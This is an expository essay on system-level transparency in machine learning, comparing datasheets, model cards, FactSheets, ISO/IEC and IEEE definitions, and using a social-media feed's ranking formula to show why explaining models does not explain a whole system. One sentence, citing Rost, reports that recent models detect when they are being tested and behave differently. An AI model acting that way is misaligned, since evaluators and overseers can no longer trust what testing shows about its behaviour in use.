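# System-Level Transparency in Machine Learning: Meanings, Methods and Tests

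## Machine-learning systems, their parts and the documents that describe them

System-level transparency in machine learning is openness about a deployed service as a whole. It covers the trained models, as well as the data, hand-written rules, screens and people that turn the models' outputs into what a person encounters. The topic arose because services such as social media feeds and translation tools often run several models at once, while the best-known ways of documenting machine learning describe a single model or dataset.

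A social media feed combines models, a formula, hand-written rules and human reviewers, but the user sees only the resulting order of posts. When someone opens the app, the service has far more posts available than it can show, so it must rank them. For each candidate post, three separate models estimate the chances that this person will like it, comment on it or hide it. A classifier, a model that sorts things into categories, estimates whether the post breaks the platform's rules. A formula then multiplies each of the three probabilities by a weight the company has chosen, adds the results for likes and comments, and subtracts the result for hides to get a single score. Posts that seem to break the platform's rules move down the list or drop out of it. The service then applies rules that an employee wrote by hand, for example that two posts by the same account should not appear in a row.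 Human reviewers check posts that the classifier or other users have flagged, and they can take a post down or put it back.

Real feeds follow the same plan with more stages. Meta's engineering post *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes Explore, the part of Instagram where people look for something new. A retrieval stage picks thousands of candidates out of billions of items. A light neural network narrows these down, and a heavier one takes the best 100 and predicts clicks, likes and requests to see less. The weighted formula then combines these predictions, and a final pass can remove potentially harmful items and reorder the rest according to business rules. Engineers train the light network to predict which items the heavy one would rank highest, so a full account of the light network has to include the heavy one. They can retrain both every hour. The system's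 behavior also depends on what Meta calls "literally hundreds of tunable parameters", including the weights in the formula and the number of items to fetch from each source.

A *model*, then, is a trained function that turns an input into a prediction, a score or generated content. The like-predictor is one. A *system* is one or more models together with the data, rules, interfaces and people that turn their outputs into a result someone meets. A *component* is any part of a system that one can describe separately, whether or not it learned anything from data, so the weighted formula and the team of reviewers are components just as much as the classifier is. (Meta's engineers call their formula a "value model", but it is a weighted sum whose weights they adjust to suit the company's goals, which puts it closer to a rule.)

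Components can themselves be systems. Meta's *Instagram Feed Ranking System Card*, a public overview of the main Instagram feed, labels the part that scores posts a "model" and the merging of scores an "action", but labels the search for candidate posts and the filter for rule-breaking content each a "system". A component's position also matters. Explore applies scores for harmful content as a filter after the ranking formula. Feed's final ordering uses predictions that a post is problematic along with all the other predictions, according to Meta's *Ranking and content*. A description of the classifier alone would not show which arrangement a service uses.

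The *developer* builds a model or system, and the *deployer* puts it to use. Meta does both for its own feeds. A newspaper that buys a classifier to screen reader comments is only a deployer, and it may know little about how the developer trained it. A *stakeholder* is anyone who uses, is affected by, certifies, investigates or regulates a system. Stakeholders in a Meta feed include the person scrolling, a shop owner whose posts have stopped reaching customers, and a regulator who wants to know whether this happens to many shops. They need different information, so a document that satisfies one may be useless to another.

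### Why outsiders cannot see how a system works

People affected by an automated system may not know that it exists. In a 2015 study by Motahhare Eslami, which the textbook chapter *Transparency and Accountability* recounts, 62 percent of the Facebook users did not know that Facebook curated their feeds. When stories were missing, participants often thought that friends had chosen to exclude them. Learning about the curation surprised and angered them, but at a later follow-up they were about as satisfied with Facebook as before, used it more actively and felt more in control. *Transparency and Accountability* also notes that people who apply for a loan or await sentencing often cannot tell whether the decision was made by a human, a hand-written procedure, a trained model or a mixture of these.

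An outsider also learns little from knowing only that a system exists. The usual explanation comes from the researcher Jenna Burrell, who distinguished three forms of opacity in 2016. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarizes them clearly.

One cause of opacity is deliberate secrecy, by a company or state that wants to protect itself or conceal something. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Any reviewer with statistical training could assess its statistical model, but trade-secret protection prevents them from doing so. Meta has likewise published the form of the formula for its Explore feed but not the values of the weights, which determine whether a like counts for more than a click.

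Burrell's next form of opacity is lack of technical knowledge. Reading and writing code is a specialist skill, so publishing the feed's source code would not help most of its users understand how it works. It might not help specialists much either. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that the codebase of a working recommender is extremely large and may reveal little to a reader who lacks the posts and user data it runs on.

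The remaining form is complexity, which persists even for a skilled reader with full access. Machine-learning algorithms optimize over very many dimensions at once, and humans do not reason that way. Even a model's designer may be unable to follow the logic of its calculation, according to *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*. In *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*, Facebook managers Lada, Wang and Yan (2021) called the ranking system behind the feed "incredibly complex, with many layers".

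That remark about layers points to a kind of complexity that Burrell's third form, as its summarizers present it, does not quite capture. Rost describes cases in which reviewers can understand each part but are overwhelmed by the number of parts or of their combinations. Rost's example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which can review any one of the more than 1,250 medical devices with machine learning that it has authorized but is strained by the whole portfolio. The same problem can arise in a feed with hundreds of settings. Each setting may be a number that an engineer can explain in a sentence, yet nobody may be able to work out their combined effect by reading them.

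Burrell separated the forms of opacity because they call for different remedies, but writers who use the scheme disagree on what those remedies are. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* proposes regulation and education against secrecy and ignorance, and treats complexity as inherent to machine learning. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* predicts that explanations will reduce the opacity caused by complexity and ignorance, but describes secrecy as hard to remove and sometimes right to keep. Rost thinks that forced disclosure can deal with secrecy, but adds a case outside the original scheme, in which recent models detect that someone is testing them and behave differently. Even an evaluator with full access to such a model may be unable to determine what it will do in use.

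*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* places hope in explanation, but an explanation technique needs a model to explain, and outsiders often cannot find out which models a multi-model system contains. *AI data transparency* (2024) searched for public information on the models behind 54 systems connected with AI incidents and found no identifiable model for 29 of them. Recommender systems were among the hard cases, and the study gives two likely reasons: many different algorithms contribute to one function, and companies want to keep the workings private. Even Meta's published overviews of its recommenders tended to mention "multiple models" without naming them. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company that declines to list its models is hiding them or has no short list to give.

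### Datasheets, model cards and FactSheets

Researchers proposed documents for the parts of machine-learning systems, and for the services that developers rent out, before anyone proposed one for whole systems. Three of these proposals became standard references. All three appeared in 2018 and drew on industries that had been describing their products for longer.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that the data used to train and test models come with a datasheet, just as even the simplest electronic component comes with one listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The datasheet's questions follow the life of a dataset, covering why it was created, what it contains, how it was collected, cleaned and labeled, what it is and is not fit for, how it is distributed and who maintains it. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions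 to require more than a yes or no. In early trials at two large technology companies, product teams tended to skip questions about law and ethics when these had their own section, so Gebru and colleagues moved them into the other sections.

A datasheet for the feed would cover, for example, the record of past likes and hides used to train the like-predictor, but not the predictor itself or anything downstream of it. Gebru and colleagues acknowledged this limit, noting that electronic components end up in systems whose behavior "may be far removed from the roles of the components themselves". They also stated that a datasheet is not meant as proof of what a dataset contains, and that data which changes very often would need a modified format. A feed whose operator retrains its models every hour would need such a format.

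*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) extended documentation from the data to the trained model. A model card is a one- or two-page record with nine sections: basic details of the model, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Its distinctive requirement is that results be broken down by group, and by combinations of groups such as age with gender, because a good average can hide a high error rate for some people.

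One of Mitchell and colleagues' two worked examples resembles the feed's rule-breaking classifier. It documents a model from Perspective API, a service of the Google sister company Jigsaw, that scores how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. The first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did much better. The card usefully shows this difference term by term. It also states that the model is meant to support human moderators, not for fully automated moderation. But a model card has no place for facts about a given website's system, such as whether the website keeps to this intended use, what score it treats as too high, and what then happens to the comment. Mitchell and colleagues also conceded that a card's accuracy depends on its creator's honesty, and they did not expect standardization to prevent misleading cards any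 time soon.

IBM's FactSheets come closest to documenting a whole system. In *FactSheets*, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) focused on AI services, which are functions that customers call over the internet without seeing what lies behind them. Their example is a speech translation service that needs separate models to recognize the speech, translate it and synthesize the new audio, and possibly another to judge tone. They argued that documenting each model would not be enough, because a system built from safe components may be unsafe, and it may also be possible to build a safe system from unsafe components. They therefore proposed testing the service as a unit and describing its purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage (the history of its data and models).

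Arnold and colleagues modeled FactSheets on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a manufacturer's written assurance that its product meets a specification. The supplier usually runs the tests itself. Arnold and colleagues wanted FactSheets to be voluntary at first, and they let suppliers withhold information by answering "Proprietary". Their sample FactSheet, for an imaginary fingerprint-checking service, uses that answer for how the supplier trained the models, when it last updated them, and how it monitors them for declining performance.

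The questions cover which algorithms a service uses, which datasets went into it, how well it performs, and whether a human checks the output before anyone acts on it. The larger gap is that none covers the order in which the models run or how their outputs combine, even though the case for FactSheets rests on the observation that the combination matters. Where a service includes models from several suppliers, Arnold and colleagues suggest attaching a FactSheet for each component "along with any necessary additional information", but don't specify what that information would be. The format is also limited because it is meant mainly for software developers who build on the service, rather than for people affected by its output, such as someone whose posts are ranked lower or whose fingerprint isn't recognised.

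Documents for single parts nevertheless became popular. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) counts more than 2,000 citations each for datasheets and model cards, and notes that Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing open models, has adopted model cards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends requiring a datasheet for every training dataset before it enters an organization's registry.

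A full set of these documents would give an outsider a datasheet for the record of likes, a card for each predictor and another for the classifier. None of them would cover the weights, the hand-written rules or the instructions to reviewers. In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (2022), Procope, Cheema and colleagues at Meta similarly argued that documents for single models and datasets may miss what happens when data passes through several models, ordinary software and human reviewers in turn, or when one model takes another's output as its input. They proposed a further document, the system card, to describe the components together. Their proposal raised the wider question of what it would take to make the whole service transparent, not only one of its models.

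## What the literature means by system-level transparency

Most guidelines for AI include transparency, but they do not all define it the same way. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, cite a survey of 84 sets of ethical guidelines in which transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73. Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, in *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, compared seven standards, guidelines and laws, including the European Union's AI Act, and found that no two defined transparency in fully compatible ways.

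Three of the seven documents had no clear definition, and readers often have to infer the goal from the listed measures. In all seven, the right information depends on the audience, but only four name testers or auditors as an audience, and only two clearly name regulators. Most also assume that a single manufacturer makes the whole system, which fits Meta's feeds but not a newspaper that buys its comment classifier. Some of the differences are due to age, since most of the documents were written before large language models were widely sold. The ratings also involved judgment. At least two of the researchers read each document, and the group marked a point "unclear" when it could not agree.

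Those seven documents deal with AI transparency in general. Writers who discuss whole systems use the idea in four main senses: how models fit together, a level in a classification of information, openness about a system's life cycle, and giving information to a particular person. Only Procope and colleagues at Meta define the phrase "system-level transparency". The others define transparency and apply it to a system, or use "system-level" as a heading.

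### Four senses of the term

The composition sense comes from the paper that proposed Meta's system card. Procope and colleagues wrote that system-level transparency provides "insight into how an ensemble of models work together", and gave ranking and recommendation as the typical cases. "Ensemble" is looser here than in most machine-learning writing, where it means several models that make the same prediction so that their answers can be averaged. The feed's models predict different things: likes, comments and hides.

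Taken literally, this wording covers only models. A company could satisfy it by describing its three predictors and their connections while leaving out the hand-written rules. Procope and colleagues clearly wanted more, because they also asked for documentation of how data passes through human reviewers and ordinary software. Since details could help an attacker reverse-engineer the system, they envisaged different levels of access for different people. An expert might want to judge whether the models are appropriate, while a user might want to know which personal information the system uses, for what purpose, and how to opt out.

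ISO and IEC, two bodies that publish international technical standards, use "system-level" to name one part of a classification. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), whose number is 12792, defines transparency as "the property of a system that stakeholders receive relevant information about the system". It then sorts that information into four levels. The context level concerns society and the environment, including labor practices and the needs of consumers. The model level covers what a model does, how its developers built it, and how correct its results are. The dataset level covers where data came from, what it contains, its biases, and how someone prepared and maintains it. The system level has six main headings:

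- basic information about the system
- organizational processes, meaning governance, the management system, and the management of risk and quality
- applicability, which includes the system's intended purposes, capabilities and limitations, as well as recommended and precluded uses
- technical characteristics, which include expected inputs and outputs, the data the system receives in operation, logging and storage, system decomposition, the programming interface, human factors, deployment methods and configuration management
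- access to internal elements
- quality and performance, which includes verification and validation, measurements taken while the system runs, and comparison with alternatives

Much of this has little to do with machine learning. Under these headings, the operator of a feed would describe the feed's parts, who manages its risks, what it is not suitable for and what it logs. But a taxonomy only names and describes kinds of information, so it does not specify how much a company must disclose under each heading. ISO and IEC intend it as a basis for standards for particular industries, technologies or regions. In *BS EN ISO/IEC 12792*, a post about the draft, Serwano, a consulting manager at the British standards body BSI, likewise calls it a starting point for further discussion. The standard mentions feedback loops but does not analyze them in detail. These loops matter for a feed because people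 can only like the posts they see, and those likes help to train the next version of the predictor.

In the life-cycle sense, transparency is about what people did and decided while building and running a system. Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems*, define it as "the openness associated with the decisions and actions during the system lifecycle". They were designing audit criteria for systems that help to make decisions about, for example, credit or bail. The openness they describe covers the system's existence, the reasons for building it, data collection, model design, and the records that the operator keeps during use. Good design records let an auditor trace a later fault to a specific decision and the people responsible for it. A company can be open directly, to the public, or indirectly, to auditors, so it can be transparent in this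 sense without publishing everything. Gursoy and Kakadiaris value this openness as a means to accountability.

Li, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Trustworthy AI*, give a similar definition but pay more attention to the running software. They treat AI as a software system and say that transparency "seeks to disclose information regarding its entire lifecycle", including its purposes, data sources, hardware requirements, configurations, working conditions, expected usage and performance. They reserve "explainability" for understanding how a model makes decisions. They add that facts about how developers created a system often do not fully reveal how it works, because its internal processes are complex and keep changing. Some systems therefore also need transparency while they run, through an interface that shows the basis of a decision or, in a self-driving car, a log that engineers can analyze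 later.

Sources disagree about when a system's life cycle ends, and accounts of the "entire" life cycle tend to stop while the system is still in use. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) describes a life cycle that runs "from conception through retirement", while the OECD's version stops at operation and monitoring. Of the seven documents they examined, Genovesi and colleagues found that only the ISO/IEC standard explicitly addresses transparency when a system is retired, and they found no concrete measures for it there.

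*A Multistakeholder Approach Towards Evaluating AI Transparency Mechanisms* (Lucic, Srikumar and colleagues, 2021) draws a seemingly similar distinction. Behavior-based transparency concerns how a model makes decisions, while process-based transparency concerns the whole modeling pipeline from development to production, including where the data came from and which team is responsible for monitoring. The paper suggests that an executive deciding whether to deploy a model might learn more from its model card than from figures showing how much each input contributed to five predictions. But it defines both kinds of transparency as insight into "an ML model". A feed that uses four models could have an excellent account of the process behind each one and still lack any account of how their outputs combine. Process-based transparency therefore covers the same time span as the life-cycle sense,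 but not the whole system.

In the fourth sense, transparency is the passing of information from one party to another. Winfield and colleagues describe a draft of IEEE 7001, a standard from a professional association of engineers. It applies to "autonomous systems", which include robots, chatbots and software that recommends whether to grant a loan. The draft defines transparency as a "transfer of information from an autonomous system or its designers" to someone with a stake in the system. The information must be "honest", "relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behavior", and presented "at a level of abstraction and in a form meaningful to the stakeholder".

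Winfield and colleagues explain that "honest" excludes true but misleading information as well as false information. They say the definition mentions designers because designers are responsible for providing information within the larger system of people and machines that includes the technology. The draft distinguishes five groups of stakeholders: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. What counts as meaningful varies between them. The owner of a care robot may want a plain answer to "why did you do that?", while an investigator needs details of the events before an accident and, ideally, of the robot's internal decisions.

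### Who tells what to whom

The definitions differ in the information they call for, in what it concerns, and in who gives it to whom.

| Sense | Work | Information | Subject | Recipient | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | Procope and colleagues | How the models and other components interact | A working system with several models | Experts and ordinary users, with different access | In their proposal, the team that documents the system |
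| Level of description | ISO/IEC | Items under the six system-level headings | One system, with its models, datasets and context at separate levels | Any stakeholder to whom the information is relevant | Not specified in the definition |
| Life-cycle openness | Gursoy and Kakadiaris; Li and colleagues | Decisions, actions, records, purposes and performance | A system over its life cycle | The public, users, operators, auditors or government | The system's owner or operator, for Gursoy and Kakadiaris |
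| Transfer | Winfield and colleagues | Honest and meaningful information about causes | An action, decision or behavior of a system | A member of one of five stakeholder groups | The system or its designers |

Who must provide the information matters most when several organizations share a system. Suppose a newspaper buys a comment classifier and removes any comment with a toxicity score above 0.8. The classifier's designers may not know about this threshold, and the newspaper may not know how they trained the classifier. The IEEE definition names designers but not deployers. The newspaper could count as the designer of its own moderation system, but the definition does not settle this. Gursoy and Kakadiaris hold the owner or operator accountable, which makes the newspaper responsible even for facts that only its supplier has. The ISO/IEC definition avoids the problem because it requires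 that stakeholders receive the information but does not specify who must provide it.

The definitions also differ on whether anyone has to receive the information. A company can be open in the life-cycle sense by publishing good documentation that no affected person reads. The IEEE definition requires that information be transferred, so a document in an archive would not be enough. The ISO/IEC definition requires that stakeholders *receive* relevant information, but the next paragraph of the standard says that transparency lets them *have access* to it. These are different requirements, since someone can have access to a 200-page technical file without receiving any of the information in it.

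The meaning of "relevant" also differs between definitions. In the IEEE definition, information is relevant if it concerns the causes of what a system did. ISO and IEC count environmental effects as part of a system's context, so the electricity that a feed consumes could be relevant under their definition, even though it has no bearing on why a particular post moved down the list. Only the IEEE definition explicitly requires honesty. Procope and colleagues could also reject a false diagram of a feed, but they would have to argue that it gives hardly any "insight" into how the feed's models work together.

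### Where ISO's levels divide the composition of a system

The literature disagrees most sharply about where information on the connections between models belongs. For Procope and colleagues, system-level transparency is meant to provide this information. One of their two reasons for proposing a new document was that models often depend on the outputs of other models. ISO/IEC puts "dependence on other models" at the model level, although it puts "system decomposition" at the system level.

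In this division, the parts of Instagram's Explore, including the retrieval stage, the light network, the heavy network and the final rules, would be listed under system decomposition. The fact that the light network was trained on the heavy network's rankings would most naturally go under dependence on other models. A regulator who asked only for the system-level information might therefore learn that Explore has two ranking networks but not that one was trained on the other's rankings.

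ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2024), the draft on which national standards bodies voted, explains the split by assigning different subjects to each level. The system level documents how a system interacts with its environment, for example through its recommended uses or programming interface, while the model level concerns internal functioning. This explains why dependence between models is at the model level, but it makes the position of system decomposition odd, since a system's division into parts is internal. The published version dropped this description of the system level from its introduction. It also changed the heading above "dependence on other models" from "Usage" to "Usage and model interplay", apparently to make relations between models easier to find, but left them at the model level. The draft does say that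 the levels provide complementary information and that people can consider all of them for a given system, so the safest reading is that an account of composition needs at least two levels.

The boundaries of "model" and "system" are also unclear. ISO/IEC's terminology standard, from which the taxonomy takes its terms, defines a model as a physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of something. Under that broad definition, the feed's weighted formula might count as a model even though nobody trained it, and its weights would then belong at the model level. The same standard defines an AI system as an "engineered system" that generates outputs for human-defined objectives, which fits the software better than a room of reviewers, although the taxonomy does have a system-level heading for human factors. Gursoy and Kakadiaris define the system much more broadly, as the software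 together with its social and technical context. Two companies could therefore each give a complete description of "the system" and differ on whether it includes the reviewers' instructions.

### Four hard cases

**An open-weight model inside an undocumented product.** The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters for anyone to download. Suppose a company builds a customer-service chatbot on such a model. It adds instructions, a search over its help pages and a filter for unsuitable answers, but publishes nothing about them. An engineer can't find out what the filter blocks by testing the model.

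This chatbot is not transparent in any of the four senses. Nobody outside the company can see how its components work together, and a customer who gets a wrong answer is not told why. In ISO's scheme, the model's developer may have provided plenty of model-level information, but there is almost no system-level information. The published parameters might count as access to an internal element of the chatbot, but only if the company reveals which model it uses. Even the model may not be transparent in the life-cycle sense, because a file of parameters contains no record of the decisions behind its training. Li and colleagues say open-source systems contribute significantly to "algorithmic transparency", which is roughly as far as the openness extends here.

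**A fully documented pipeline around an uninterpretable model.** Suppose a feed's operator documents the data, the order of the stages, the weights, the rules and the reviewers' instructions, and keeps detailed logs, but the like-predictor is a neural network whose calculations nobody can follow. This feed is transparent in the composition sense. It can also meet ISO's system level, because the operator could write something informative under all six headings, none of which is about explaining individual outputs. The network doesn't prevent the operator from being open about the life cycle either. Gursoy and Kakadiaris state that transparency does not necessarily produce explainable or interpretable models, and Li and colleagues treat explainability as a separate matter.

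The IEEE definition gives a less clear answer. Winfield and colleagues consider a nearly identical case and ask whether something is transparent if people can inspect all its parts but can't understand the behavior that emerges from them. They leave the question open, though they suggest that deep neural networks are more clearly a problem for explainability than for transparency in general. The answer may depend on which component was responsible, so the same feed could be transparent about some decisions but not others. If the filter removed a post, its author can find an understandable reason in the log. If the post sank because the predictor gave it a low score, the log shows the score but doesn't explain it.

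**A bare notice that the user is talking to an AI.** The idea behind such notices is older than today's chatbots. Under a British research council's principles for robotics, a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". The IEEE draft standard is the most generous to these notices. A system reaches the lowest level of transparency for the general public by identifying itself as a machine, and one level for one group is enough for compliance. Winfield and colleagues warn that simply calling such a system compliant would be misleading. The notice also fits awkwardly with their own definition, because the user learns that a machine produced the reply, which is relevant to the cause, but not why it produced that reply and not another.

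A notice contributes less in the other senses of system-level transparency. It provides no information about a system's composition and almost none of the information in ISO's system level. Gursoy and Kakadiaris treat information about a system's existence as the starting point for transparency, so a notice is only a first step toward life-cycle openness. Standards writers also disagree about whether a notice is necessary. Most of the seven documents that Genovesi and colleagues compared require one, but ISO/IEC's terminology standard does not, and Genovesi and colleagues could not tell whether IEEE 7000, a separate standard on ethical design, does.

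**Published training data and silence about deployment.** A developer releases all of its model's training data but does not say which products use the model, or how. Under ISO's scheme, the developer is fully transparent at the dataset level and not at all at the system level. ISO/IEC's draft explains that datasets have a separate level partly because people can reuse them in several systems. The release provides no transparency in the composition sense, because data alone does not show which components a product has. It provides some in the life-cycle sense, but only for an early stage, and Li and colleagues ask for transparency across the entire life cycle. In their example, users of a biometric identification system want to know why it collects their data and what happens to it afterward, and they cannot learn this from the training data.

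The IEEE definition requires a form that is meaningful to the stakeholder, so whether the release counts as a transfer depends on who looks at it. A safety certifier may need details of the training data's composition and origin, and a researcher investigating a biased result may find its cause there. Someone the system has wrongly rejected will learn very little from several million records, so the same release can make the system more transparent to the researcher but not to them.

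### The default meaning

From here on, "system-level transparency" on its own means the availability of relevant information about a whole system, including how its components work together. This extends the composition sense from models to every component, so it also covers weights, rules and reviewers. Of the hard cases, only the fully documented feed meets this definition.

The definition leaves out two of the IEEE conditions, that information be honest and that it be meaningful to its recipient. Both matter, but testing them takes different evidence. For example, someone would have to compare a company's diagram of its feed with the software to see whether it is accurate, and ask shop owners whether they can use it.

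## Why explaining a model does not explain the system, and the reverse

Explaining every model in a company's feed would not explain the order of posts, which also depends on the weights and rules. Someone could know all the weights and rules and be unable to say why a model made a particular prediction.

### Transparency of a single model

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) treats transparency as some understanding of how a model works, and describes three levels of it. *Simulatability* applies to the entire model and means that a person can take an input and the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. *Decomposability* applies to the parts and means that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. *Algorithmic transparency* applies to the training algorithm. Mathematicians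 can prove that training a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, will reach a unique solution, but they have no such guarantee for modern deep neural networks.

No type of model has these properties automatically. Lipton pointed out that a decision tree can be too deep to follow, and that a linear model's weights can mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include signs of old age or weak immunity.

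Later writers kept Lipton's three terms but sometimes changed their meanings. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) defines algorithmic transparency as the ability to understand the procedure a model uses to generate its output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) similarly applies the term to models whose mathematical process from input to output can be examined. A company that calls its model "algorithmically transparent" might therefore be referring to how the model learned or how it runs.

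Many models have none of these properties, so researchers try to explain them after training. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, distinguishes global explanation, a general understanding of "how an overall system works", from local explanation of a particular prediction or decision. LIME, a popular local method, makes small changes to an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Local explanations can expose faults. Weller gives the example of a classifier that seems to tell wolves from huskies but relies on snow in the background.

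The phrase "overall system" promises more than a global explanation usually provides. Weller illustrates the difficulties with a single image classifier, and Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, defines global methods as explaining how a model as a whole functions. A global explanation of the feed's like-predictor would describe which kinds of post it expects people to like, and would stop there. (Mittelstadt calls all of this "interpretability" and reserves "transparency" for information about how people design, test and govern a system, which is close to the life-cycle sense.)

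### Creel's functional, structural and run transparency

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) starts with larger systems, such as climate models and the software physicists use to sort particle collisions. Creel sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of expertise, and asks what skilled people who build and use such a system can know about it.

*Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules it uses to turn an input into an output. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code realizes that algorithm, including how its subcomponents relate. *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and input data it used. Having one of these does not guarantee the others. For example, cosmologists knew which function two standard software packages implemented,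 but found coding errors only when they compared the packages' results. Reading the code also won't reveal that cosmic rays have corrupted a balloon-borne telescope's data.

Creel's three kinds of transparency can apply to a whole system, or at least to its software. For the feed, functional transparency would mean knowing the formula, the weights, the rules and what the predictors compute. Structural transparency would mean knowing how the code divides this work and passes data between its parts. Run transparency would mean knowing which version of each model, weight and rule was in use when one person opened the app on Tuesday morning, and what data went in. The scheme is about programs, so it fits human reviewers less well. Their judgment isn't code, although a log can record their decisions.

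Creel also objects to calling a whole program transparent because one path through it has been traced. A program may have one path that is easy to follow, such as one that ends immediately in an error message, and many that nobody can follow. We therefore learn little about how the feed treats other posts by tracing a single post through it.

Knowing the parts of a climate model may not be enough to understand the whole. Modelers join sub-models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation, then add kludges, which are local fixes that make the program work but have no theoretical justification. The model may appear to have a tidy high-level algorithm, but the kludges can change what it computes, and a scientist who understood every sub-model perfectly would still miss that change.

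### The same predictions in a different order

The feed's formula makes the point with less machinery. Suppose the company has chosen these weights:

Score = P(like) + 3 × P(comment) − 10 × P(hide)

For one user, the models give post A a 0.20 chance of a like, 0.10 of a comment and 0.02 of a hide. Post B gets 0.30, 0.02 and 0.01. The scores are:

- Post A: 0.20 + 3 × 0.10 − 10 × 0.02 = 0.30
- Post B: 0.30 + 3 × 0.02 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.26

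Post A comes first. The company then cuts the weight of comments from 3 to 1. Post A's score falls to 0.10 and post B's to 0.22, so B comes first. Any comment weight below 2.5 puts B ahead, because with a weight of *w* post A scores 0.10*w* and post B scores 0.20 + 0.02*w*.

Suppose instead that the company restores the weight of 3 but halves the score of borderline posts, which come close to breaking the platform's rules. The classifier had already rated post A as borderline, but the system had not used that rating until now. A's score drops to 0.15, and B leads again.

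| Setting | Post A | Post B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 0.30 | 0.26 | A |
| Comment weight cut to 1 | 0.10 | 0.22 | B |
| Original weights, borderline posts halved | 0.15 | 0.26 | B |

The models, the posts and the user stayed the same throughout. A local explanation that A was likely to attract comments because it ended in a question would be true in every row of the table. The author of post A could receive accurate explanations of all three predictions and the borderline rating, both before and after the fall, and find no difference between the two sets.

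### An argument that model explanations are insufficient

The example supports a general argument:

1. What a system does depends on how it combines its components, as well as on what each model outputs.
2. An explanation of a model covers how that model produces its output, not what the rest of the system does with it.
3. An account that would be equally true whichever post came first can't explain why one of them did.
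4. So explanations of the models, even of all of them, do not explain the order of the posts.

The order of posts depends more on the formula in some cases than in others. If all three predictions had favored post A over post B, any formula that rewarded likes and comments and penalized hides would have put A first. An outsider who knew only this about the formula, and that no other rule applied, could have explained the order from the predictions.

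Some systems also add very little to their model. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes a language model from a system built on it. The model only returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the system uses these probabilities to produce text. The simplest system is a model plus a method for picking tokens. The most complex include systems that use tools or several models, and groups of interacting AI systems, which the paper compares to a flock of birds. It concludes that model explanations have limited power when the relation between model and system is complex or poorly understood.

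An explanation of one model generally doesn't describe the rest of the system. But a model may take another model's output as its input, or learn to imitate it, as Explore's light network does with the heavy one. A good explanation of such a model will include the other model, but not a weight that the system applies after both have run.

The most disputable premise is that an explanation must distinguish the actual outcome from the alternative. Explanations can be partial, and the 0.10 chance of a comment is surely part of the reason A came first. So the outcome is incompletely explained rather than unexplained. But a partial explanation is little help to an author who wants to know why a post fell on Tuesday, because the missing part is the only part that changed.

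### Treating the whole pipeline as one model

One could reply that the predictors, formula and rules together turn an input into an output, so the whole system can be treated as one large model and explained that way. LIME requires only the ability to submit inputs and observe outputs. An engineer could make a few hundred slightly altered versions of post A, run the entire feed on each, and find out which features of the post raised or lowered its final score. Because the entire feed runs each time, the result would include the full effect of the weights and rules.

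End-to-end explanation works for an automated feed with fixed rules and a single owner. It even shows the effect of cutting the comment weight from 3 to 1, since features that attract comments would count for a third as much. But it can't identify the cause. The explanation would be exactly the same if the company had kept the weight at 3 and the comment-predictor's outputs had all shrunk to a third of their former size. In Creel's terms, the method provides some functional transparency but no structural transparency, and an account of how the components work together needs both.

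Building a system from several interacting components also limits the choice of explanation method. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey of such systems, notes that engineers can't train them end to end like a single neural network because the components are not differentiable, so gradients can't be passed back through them from the output. The survey is about improving these systems, but the same obstacle would block explanation methods that rely on gradients.

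Human reviewers are harder to explain with LIME because it would need a reviewer's verdict on hundreds of slightly different versions of the same post, and seeing earlier versions would affect how the reviewer judged later ones. An engineer could train a model on the reviewers' past decisions and use it in their place, but LIME would then explain the model rather than the reviewers. Reviewers can also give reasons for their decisions. Lipton counts these as explanations after the fact, which may be useful but are unlikely to reveal how the brain reached its decision.

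A system whose rules change has no single function to explain. Procope and colleagues note that developers often retrain or replace the models in a system, and the company can change a weight at any time. An explanation computed on Monday therefore describes only Monday's feed. The operator could preserve run transparency by keeping every old version and rerunning the right one. But explaining why a post ranked lower on Tuesday than on Monday requires comparing the two days' functions, and an explanation of either one alone won't show the difference.

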